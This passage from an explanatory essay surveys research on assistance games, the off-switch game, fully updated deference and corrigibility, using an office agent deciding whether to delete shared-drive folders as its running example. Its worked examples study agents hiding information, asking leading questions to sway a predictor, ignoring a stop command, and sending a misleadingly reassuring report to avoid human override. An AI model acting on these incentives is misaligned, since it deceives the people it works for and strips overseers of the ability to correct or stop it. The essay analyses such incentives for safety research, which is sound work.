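This approach uses the posterior directly and doesn't need a reward function, but it can still hide a judgement about scale. Say the worker's goal is to have room for Friday's upload, and the safety goal is that nobody loses a file they need. With invented numbers, deleting achieves the first goal with probability 0.99 and the second with 0.80, while compressing achieves them with probabilities 0.70 and 0.999. If the two goals are independent, deleting scores 0.79 and compressing 0.70, so the agent deletes. The score counts a missed upload and a lost contract as equally bad failures.

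A separate limit on harm would prevent this, and Bengio's sketch includes a guardrail. The same neural network would output both the action to take and the probability of harm. Developers would train both abilities together so that the policy doesn't learn to exploit errors in the guardrail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that asking a Scientist AI for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents. Picking highly probable plans might resemble maximising a reward, and a goal that is hard to achieve safely might push the system towards loopholes in the safety rule. Bengio now believes he can extend the predictor's mathematical guarantees to the agent, but he describes this work as recent, and the interview gives only an outline.

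He also expects ambiguity to make the system more careful. If a statement about harm has several interpretations, the predicted probability moves away from 0 and 1, and the guardrail will probably reject the request. This works well when the interpretations have similar weights. If two interpretations are equally likely and carry risks of 0% and 90%, the predicted probability of harm is 45%, which would exceed any sensible limit. In the legal documents example it is 4.5%, and the action goes ahead. The guardrail can catch an unlikely interpretation with serious consequences only if it evaluates the interpretations separately or uses a lower limit.

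### The cost of refusing too much

Every rule that guards against unlikely harm also gives up some likely benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in experiments.

With D at 0.98, always compressing is worth 400 units over 100 requests, while always deleting is worth 780, even though about two of the deletions would destroy something the office needs. If each of those losses counted as −1,000 units instead of −100, always deleting would be worth −1,020. Whether the worst-case rule is too cautious therefore depends on how bad the loss is compared with the benefit of extra space, and the scale problem makes that comparison hard to learn from behaviour.

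A strict guardrail can also rule out every option, including doing nothing. If the drive stays full, Friday's upload fails, which is also a harm under some plausible reading of the safety rule. Compressing the folders might break a program that reads them. The agent then needs a fallback, such as the mentor in Cohen and Hutter's design. Bengio and colleagues suggest handing ambiguous cases to people or using a simpler AI system that is guaranteed to stay within narrower limits.

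In the earlier post, Bengio argues that the serious danger is missing a true hypothesis that predicts harm. Wrongly treating a false hypothesis as plausible is not too worrying, in his view, because it only makes the AI more conservative. This argument is good when the harm is a catastrophe, but weaker for an office agent that handles hundreds of routine requests a week, because a worker who has to approve every deletion may soon approve them all without reading them.

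## How does an inferred objective differ from an assistance game?

Before large language models became prominent, alignment researchers discussed a plan that resembles deriving an objective from a posterior. Developers would collect a huge record of human behaviour, use IRL to recover a reward function, and train an agent to maximise that reward. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes this plan as very naive and presents assistance games as a response to some of its problems. Replacing the single reward with a posterior fixes one weakness, but the machine still learns first and acts afterwards. In an *assistance game*, the person and the machine act in the same environment, and the machine learns about the reward during the task.

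### One reward, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these parts:

- a set of states s of the world, which both players can see
- one set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive, where only the human knows the parameter θ
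- a starting distribution over states and θ, which both players know, and a discount factor.

In the shared-drive example, s is the contents of the drive and θ is either D (the agent may delete old folders) or K (it must keep them). The robot starts by assigning a probability of 0.8 to D and 0.2 to K. Its estimate of θ can change, but its goal is always to get the human as much reward as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning shouldn't come to want coffee for itself.

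In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern and colleagues modelled a helper that doesn't know a person's goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment. In the 2016 version, the person also makes decisions, so we can work out how someone should behave when a machine is learning from them.

Planning for two players who know different things usually takes an enormous amount of computation. Here the only difference is that the human knows θ and the robot doesn't, so the problem can be simplified by planning for an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. The coordinator gives the robot an action, and gives the human an instruction for each possible θ, such as "if D, do this; if K, do that". The coordinator's task is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole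 state and acts on beliefs about it. With 1,000 possible states of the drive and two values of θ, the POMDP has 2,000 hidden states. So the robot can play optimally knowing only the current state and its posterior over θ.

The coordinator still has many instructions to choose from. If the human has three actions, there are 3² = 9 possible instructions for two values of θ, but about 3.5 billion for twenty. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human has full information to reduce the complexity by an exponential factor. The method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational.

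### Why the person teaches

In an example from the 2016 paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The parameter θ is the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. The robot then concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is roughly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

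Ordinary IRL assumes that people demonstrate what is best for them in isolation, so it misses this incentive to teach. An office worker who knows that the agent is watching might compress a worthless folder just to show how to treat old folders in general. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots learned more from teaching than from expert demonstrations. However, a program played the human in these simulations. The reduction to a POMDP also assumes that both players agreed on a strategy beforehand, which the researchers acknowledge is infeasible in reality.

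The paper also considers a robot that learns for a while and then works alone. Once it stops receiving evidence, its best policy is to maximise the reward for the average θ in its posterior. If it considers all values of θ between 0 and 1/3 equally likely, it acts as though θ were 1/6. The same averaging turned the posterior for the shared drive into a fixed reward. A fixed objective is therefore optimal for the last stage of an assistance game, after the person has left.

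### Learning while acting

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares assistance with learning a reward first. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with showing that finding the best assistant for a person with a fixed way of acting means solving a POMDP. A solution can account for what the assistant will learn later, which changes what the assistant should do now.

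Suppose the office worker is in a meeting until noon, but the drive needs some space immediately. The agent can compress the old folders, which is worth 4 under both D and K. It can also move them to a legal archive that locks them for seven years. This frees a little more space and is worth 5 under both hypotheses. An agent with a fixed objective chooses the archive. An assistant that expects to speak to the worker at noon should compress the folders and wait, because it can still delete them if the worker says yes. Counting one unit for the interruption, this plan is worth

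0.8 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 7.8.

The assistant accepts a slightly worse result now to have more options later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalises this situation as a *delayed specification assistance game*, in which the agent learns the true reward after some time. The best policy balances expected reward against the ability to do well under a range of possible rewards.

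An assistant can also wait to see which questions matter. A system that learns before it acts has to choose in advance which of forty thousand folders to ask about. An assistant can clear the temporary files first, find that this leaves enough room for Friday's upload, and never ask about the folders. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, make the related point that developers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training, when people know least about what information would help the agent.

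### Three designs

An objective inferred from a posterior can reach the office agent in at least three ways.

| Design | Who updates the probabilities | On what evidence | What the worker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | The developer, once | Records from before deployment | Nothing within the task; someone has to replace the objective or stop the agent |
| Updating posterior | The agent | Whatever the worker does, says or corrects during the task | The agent's later actions, through any behaviour that its human model can interpret |
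| Outside predictor | The predictor, for each query | The records that the surrounding code supplies | The predictor's next answer, by adding to those records |

When the accounts department emails about the audit, an agent with a fixed objective continues as before. An agent that updates its posterior revises its estimate if its model of the human covers emails from other departments. The outside predictor uses the email if the code includes it in the query.

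The predictor's changing probabilities don't by themselves give the agent a reason to ask, although they make the design look like an assistance game. Suppose the agent queries the predictor before each action and chooses the action with the best immediate result. With D at 0.8, deleting is worth −12 and compressing 4. Asking loses one unit and frees no space, so the agent compresses. To discover that asking is worth 7.8, it has to query the predictor about how likely the worker is to say yes and how probable D would be after that. An agent that plans with these answers is effectively playing an assistance game, except that another system computes its beliefs.

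### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly used small grids and about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in a simplified Minecraft, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The goals came from a dataset of houses people had built, and the researchers reserved some for testing.

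Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from the reward. Most of the assistant's early guesses lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, the best version built only 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might benefit from stopping the person from building.

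AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, uses these outputs to try sequences of actions in simulation. It estimates the reward for each simulated step as

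Σ p(θ | h′) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where θ is the finished house and h′ is the history including the person's simulated action. This is an expected reward, but the assistant recalculates the probabilities after each simulated action by the person, so its plans can take into account what it would learn. With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

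The simulated builder also had to resemble real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and compared eight human models. Models of roughly rational builders predicted people's actions poorly, built too fast, and produced the worst assistants. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 91% of the house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

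They then compared this assistant with two others. The *pretrained* assistant had learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The *fine-tuned* assistant had also learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated builder |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
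| Pretrained | 2.3% | 240 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 241 |
| Assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

The comparison doesn't include an assistant trained on human approval. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that an action such as a step to the left is hard to judge on its own. The results therefore show a large advantage over imitation, but only argument supports the claimed advantage over training on approval.

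In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the assistance-game assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

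This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, but the setting avoids two of the hardest problems with intentions. Participants always knew exactly what they were supposed to want, because they could display the plan as a transparent blueprint. The researchers also knew the true goal in the network's training games, so they could correct its predictions directly, which developers can't do for office requests.

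### Beyond Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to apply the method to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task, hidden from the assistant. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score from the judge, which would reduce the incentive to deceive users. An assistant facing a complex task would benefit from asking questions. However, the assistant could still exploit any mistakes in the judge's reading of the description.

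In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained two language models with 30 billion parameters. One was trained to choose between acting and asking, and the other to choose between trusting and overseeing. Overman and Bayati report fewer safety violations in tool-use tasks.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who, like the assistant, doesn't know the reward at first and learns it by seeing how choices turn out. This fits an office worker who discovers what the old folders were for only when someone asks for one. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat many times. They measure performance by *assistance regret*, the gap between the total reward the pair obtained and what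 the best joint strategy in hindsight would have obtained.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) doesn't estimate the reward. A step in its proof shows that if a person's next actions depend strongly on their reward, the person must be able to do fairly well by that reward. For the shared drive, this suggests that the agent should leave the worker able to either delete or keep the folders.

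### Assistants that limit what people see

In the games described so far, both players can see the whole state of the world, but the office worker sees only what the agent reports and whatever folders they open. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant that shares the person's reward would ever have a reason to hide information.

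Sometimes the assistant has a reason to reveal more. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant installs software on a machine that doesn't keep logs, and the installation works half the time. The person can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, whereas earlier work had found that training on human approval can reward hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant has no private information, it never needs to hide anything for it and the person to do as well as possible together.

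They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same reward but give the person more information. They find three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to take such actions.

An assistant may hide information to communicate something it knows. Suppose a person wants to choose from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the other software on the machine. If it can't send messages, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides that a version is available, but someone who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the shorter list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. The assistant would also lose this reason to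 hide information if it could send messages instantly and the person understood them perfectly, but Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice because messages take time and people misunderstand them.

The second reason is to learn what someone wants. The office agent could mislabel two options to see which one the worker picks. This incentive disappears if the agent and the person can share information freely, or if the person plays optimally, which might require choosing a worse option to send a signal.

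People's mistakes can give the assistant another reason to show them less information. Suppose one of two command settings is better, and its advantage is equally likely to be 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact advantage, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a person who reads the summary chooses between expected values of 4 and 0, and gets 3.93 on average. Someone who reads the manual gets 0.73 when the advantage is 1 and 6.99 when it is 7, for an average of 3.86. The assistant should therefore show the summary, even though neither player has private information. The difference is small and depends on a particular model of error, but many people would also give a busy colleague the summary.

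Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. Office workers don't usually know an agent's policy, so a shortened list of folders could easily mislead them.

### Separating the predictor from the agent

All three reasons for interference remain even if LawZero's predictor has no stake in what happens to the folders, because the agent, not the predictor, chooses what the worker sees. The agent may still know things the worker doesn't, want to find out the worker's preferences, and expect the worker to make mistakes.

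The separation can also give the agent a new incentive to influence the records that the predictor receives. Suppose the agent can ask the worker a neutral question or a leading one. The worker says yes to the neutral question 95% of the time under D and 5% under K, but says yes to the leading one 99% of the time under both. If the record contains only the worker's reply, the predictor may treat every yes as an answer to the neutral question. A yes then raises the probability of D from 0.80 to 0.987, and the agent deletes the folders. Under the predictor's probabilities, the expected value is 6.5 for the neutral question and 7.5 for the leading one. An agent that maximises this value will ask the leading question, even though a yes to it provides no evidence and the true expected value of asking it is about −12.8.

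In a correctly specified assistance game, the agent would gain nothing by asking the leading question, because its posterior would account for the wording. A predictor would also account for the wording if its input included it. The surrounding code, not the agent, should therefore write the record and include exactly what the agent asked and showed the worker beforehand. This is straightforward for a typed question, but much harder when the agent has spent weeks deciding which folders the worker sees.

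## When does uncertainty about intentions make an agent defer?

An agent that keeps updating its beliefs about the office worker's intentions will sometimes do better by asking the worker a question, whereas an agent with a fixed objective never asks. Whether asking is better depends on what the agent already believes, the drawbacks of asking, and how reliable the answer is.

### The off-switch game

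*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small version of this decision. A robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a person, and only the person knows U. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and switching off by their averages, and gets max(E[U], 0), where E stands for the expected value. The gain from deferring is therefore

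Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's gain from deferring is never negative. Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both 0 and the average of U. The gain is zero only if the robot is already sure of the sign of U.

Δ is also the smaller of the expected harm the person could prevent by refusing and the expected benefit the person could allow by agreeing. Suppose the agent's only possible action is to delete the old folders, which is worth +10 if D is true (the agent may delete them) and −100 if K is true (it must keep them). If the probability of D is 0.8, the expected benefit is 8 and the expected harm is 20, so deferring gains 8. At 0.98, the expected harm is 2, so deferring gains 2. At 0.999, deferring gains 0.1.

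Russell's usual reason for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But the robot in this game accepts shutdown because the person's decision is evidence about U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would never do better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two options.

### The price of a question

The office agent can compress the folders instead of switching itself off, and asking costs one unit. Compared with compressing, deleting is 6 units better under D and 104 units worse under K. If D has probability p, the same reasoning gives the net gain from asking:

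min(6p, 104(1 − p)) − 1.

At p = 0.8 this is 4.8 − 1 = 3.8, the difference between 7.8 for asking and 4 for compressing. Asking is the best option only when both quantities inside the brackets are greater than 1, so p must be between 1/6 and 103/104.

| Probability of D | Delete | Compress | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −89 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 0.80 | −12 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 0.98 | 7.8 | 4 | 8.9 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 4 | 9.0 |

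Below the range, the agent compresses without asking, which at worst leaves the drive with less free space than it could have had. Above the range, it deletes without asking, and a mistake destroys the folders. Lowering the penalty for an interruption from 1 unit to 0.1 would reduce this risk, because the agent would keep asking until D reached 1039/1040.

A developer could also make the agent less certain than the evidence justifies, so that it defers more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Extra uncertainty increased its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

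### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Suppose the worker gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever hypothesis is true, and the agent does what the answer implies. Asking is then worth

0.8 × (10 − 6e) + 0.2 × (4 − 104e) − 1 = 7.8 − 25.6e.

When e is above about 15%, this falls below 4 and the agent compresses the folders without asking. Most of the loss comes from K, which has probability 0.2 and where a mistaken "yes" loses 104 units.

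The result changes if the worker makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the Boltzmann formula assumes. With β = 0.1, the worker wrongly refuses deletion 35% of the time under D, but wrongly approves it only about three times in 100,000 under K. Asking is then worth about 6.1, even though the worker gives the wrong answer 28% of the time overall. Whether the agent asks therefore depends less on how often people make mistakes than on which mistakes they make, and a worker who approves requests without reading them makes the more harmful mistake of approving deletion under K.

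Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which is large when small changes in value strongly affect the person's choice. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if people overruled it at random. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot's uncertainty and the person's discernment together outweigh that loss. A robot that is certain about U waits only if the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is certain about what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

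*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula, and finds that for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that the irrational person in this analysis unrealistically minimises utility, and that the robot doesn't learn the person's preferences. They model the person's stated preferences as messages from which the robot learns. They prove that a robot will stay under the supervision of an imperfectly rational person only if it represents its uncertainty about that person's utility. An agent that keeps only the most probable intention does not meet this condition.

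People can also appear irrational because they have no settled answer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out that someone may be unable to compare two options because they have several utility functions in mind. The office worker might want both a tidy drive and an easy audit, but have no fixed way to weigh one against the other. If the agent accepts only yes or no, the worker may say yes on Monday and no on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose this way will look error-prone to the agent. The agent may then stop asking because it has mistaken indecision for carelessness. Letting the worker answer "I can't say" would avoid this.

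### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. But an office agent that has read forty thousand folders knows a lot that the worker doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation, but still assumes that the person is rational and that both sides share the same payoff.

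In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains code that is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

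| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Someone with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and someone with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so they should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. An assistant that shares the person's goals therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, including in one case where a fully informed person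 would have used it.

The assistant bypasses the person here because asking is its only way to communicate. If it could also say which kind of code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything relevant that it has observed.

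Giving the person more information, or the assistant more messages, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always asks, for an average payoff of 1. If the person can see the full version number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the person has fewer chances to refuse. Giving the assistant one extra message can also change its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

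These policies give the person the highest possible payoff in the model, but Garber and colleagues argue that this payoff may not capture everything the person wants. That is a serious concern when the agent infers its objective. An agent that skips a question because its posterior makes asking unnecessary will skip it whether the posterior is right or wrong. Their examples involve a single decision in which asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and they don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

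### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. With other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers this a fundamental problem for the whole approach.

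Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that starts with three candidate utility functions, one of which is correct. It begins pursuing the first and sees its programmers approach the off switch, which is evidence that the first is wrong. It could then pursue a compromise between the other two, or shut down and let the programmers pursue their own goals. It expects shutting down to score fairly well on whichever function is correct, so shutting down is better if no compromise scores well on both. This argument for deference holds even if the AI is much more capable than the programmers.

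But the AI could instead avoid shutdown, gather evidence until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that function more effectively than the programmers could. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

The AI defers to people only because it expects their actions to suit the correct utility function, and if they do, it can learn about that function from those actions. Making the function impossible to learn therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the AI's reason to defer. If no observation can resolve the uncertainty, the AI can average over the possible functions and is left with one constant utility function. An agent given a fixed objective computed from a posterior is in that position from the start.

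Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While the AI doesn't know the colour, it may see some value in letting people shut it down, because they would at least use the right colour. But it would achieve its goal better by asking them what colour they like and then ignoring their objections to the paperclips.

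### The replies from defenders of assistance games

The same post quotes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, whose Center for Human-Compatible AI developed assistance games. Russell replies that continuing to observe is an action that people might want to stop. The off-switch argument therefore applies to it too, and the AI should announce the action and wait for the person's decision unless it is certain what that decision will be. The argument fails only if the observation is guaranteed to be harmless, in which case people have no reason to object.

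He also argues that the paperclip example assumes a prior that gives the true human utility function a probability of zero, and that nobody should build an agent with such a prior. Even if the prior excluded the true function, it might include one so close that maximising it would give people 99.9% of the utility they could have had. That would probably be far better than anything they could achieve unaided.

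Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that, with any learning rule anyone can currently write down, the AI's average over possible objectives would by then be far from what people value. Even a perfect rule wouldn't produce an AI that let people stop it, though they would never need to. In a LessWrong discussion of *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, one commenter agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is more to learn, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. The commenter doubts the approach for superintelligent systems for other reasons.

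To test the two sides on the shared drive, suppose the worker presses stop while the agent is preparing to delete the folders, and this lowers the probability of D to 0.5. The agent has three options:

- It can act on its current estimate. Compressing is the best choice, worth 4.
- It can stop and let the worker clear the drive by hand. If this is worth 8 under D and 3 under K, the average is 5.5.
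- It can ignore the stop command, read the worker's email until it knows whether D or K is true, and then act. This is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

With these numbers, the agent ignores the command, as Yudkowsky predicts. But the worker may have pressed stop because the agent was reading confidential email. If continuing would then do 100 units of harm, the agent should stop if it gives this explanation a probability above 1.5%. This supports Russell, because an agent with a reasonable prior would rarely be that sure that a stop command had nothing to do with what it was doing.

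The margin shrinks as the agent becomes more useful. If clearing the drive by hand were worth only 4.5 units on average, the probability would have to be above 2.5%. If it were worth less than 4, the agent would never stop, because compressing the folders would always be better. The agent can also learn why people press stop, and eventually become confident that this worker does it only out of nervousness. Overriding the command then gives the worker a better result if the agent is right, but takes away the worker's last chance to prevent the deletion if it is wrong.

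*Astral Codex Ten* concludes that the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that no one can correct. Russell's case depends on the learning process being sound, which depends on the assumptions in the human model. His 99.9% figure doesn't settle this, because it describes an objective nearly as good as the true one, and the dispute is about whether inference would produce such an objective. Uncertainty gives an office agent good reason to ask questions while it still has a lot to learn about the worker, but it is a poor safeguard once the agent has confidently learned the wrong thing.

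### Ranking deference above the task

Another approach is to build deference into the objective, so that it doesn't depend on what the agent believes about people's preferences. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate utilities in order of priority:

1. waiting for the person's decision
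2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that lower priorities can't outweigh higher ones. Suppose task payoffs range from −100 to 100, and the weights are 403 for waiting, 202 for truthfulness, 201 for reversibility and 1 for the task. Waiting scores +1 and acting without the worker's permission scores −1, so acting without permission lowers the sum by 2 × 403 = 806. The other three terms can raise it by at most 2 × 202 + 201 + 200 = 805. The agent therefore waits whether D has a probability of 0.5 or 0.999. Nayebi proves that it would also wait in Garber and colleagues' game.

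The worker then has to decide well about every action. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the person are logically independent, so an agent can obey every command and still leave the person worse off. His guarantee of benefit assumes a vigilant person who refuses any action whose expected result is worse than doing nothing. If a worker approves everything and D has probability 0.8, an agent that waits for permission to delete averages −12, whereas an agent that knew about this habit would compress the folders.

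Developers would also have to train a system to estimate these utilities. Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure in a single decision is at most a constant times the combined error in the learned utilities and the agent's planning. This bound uses the largest error across all possible situations, which is much harder to control than the average error on test data. The design doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty about preferences, but it needs accurate measures of truthfulness and reversibility.

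Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction *lexical* priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying it. Nayebi's weights work only when the task's possible value has a known limit, but lexical priority needs no such limit. The agent's preference also has to depend on the instruction, so that it prefers to shut down when the person says "shut down" and to continue when the person says "don't shut down". Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this simple rule is hard to learn from preference data.

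### Having no preference about shutdown

Benavoli and colleagues describe two theorems by Thornley that explain why a useful agent may interfere with its off switch. An agent that prefers the switch to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it to be pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

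Thornley proposes giving the agent *incomplete preferences*, so that it doesn't rank every pair of outcomes. An office agent might prefer compressing data to deleting it, but have no preference between finishing the job and being switched off halfway. Having no preference differs from rating the two outcomes as equally good, because a small improvement to one of them doesn't create a preference. If the agent rated them as exactly equal, one extra gigabyte of free space would make it prefer finishing, which would give it a reason to protect itself from the switch. The proposal leaves open how to train such an agent and how to keep the gaps in its preferences as it gets better at its task.

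Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, analyses the opposite case, an agent that ranks all outcomes and regards its goal as settled. For such an agent, the possibility that people will override it is a separate cost that doesn't depend on what the goal is. If people intervene with probability v and each intervention loses L, the expected cost is v × L. The agent can accept this cost, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or try to remove their control. Each alternative to compliance changes the agent's expected result by

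q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d).

Here q is the probability that the attempt succeeds, c is the cost of trying, and Δ is the part of the override cost that the attempt saves (above, Δ was the gain from deferring). With probability p, the attempt provokes an intervention, with cost d′ instead of the usual expected cost d.

Suppose the worker stops the office agent on 10% of jobs and each stop loses the agent 8 units, so the expected loss d is 0.8. A misleadingly reassuring report has a 90% chance of halving this expected loss and takes 0.05 units of effort. If the worker catches the deception, the agent loses 10 units instead of 0.8. If the chance of being caught is 5%, sending the report changes the agent's expected result by 0.36 − 0.05 − 0.46 = −0.15, so the agent complies. If the chance is 1%, the change is about +0.22, and the agent sends the report.

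Clark argues that giving the agent a benevolent goal doesn't remove this incentive. A goal of human welfare rules out killing people, but not managing the few who hold the override, since that may hardly affect total welfare. The analysis identifies an incentive but doesn't predict that any real agent will act on it. It also doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, or to those that expect people to correct their mistakes.

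That last exception gives an agent a reason to defer even after it has learned what someone wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly can still lack a crucial fact that the person knows. The office agent might be certain that the worker wants to delete every folder the office doesn't need, but not know that a lawyer asked for one of the folders this morning.

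## What happens when the model of the human is wrong?

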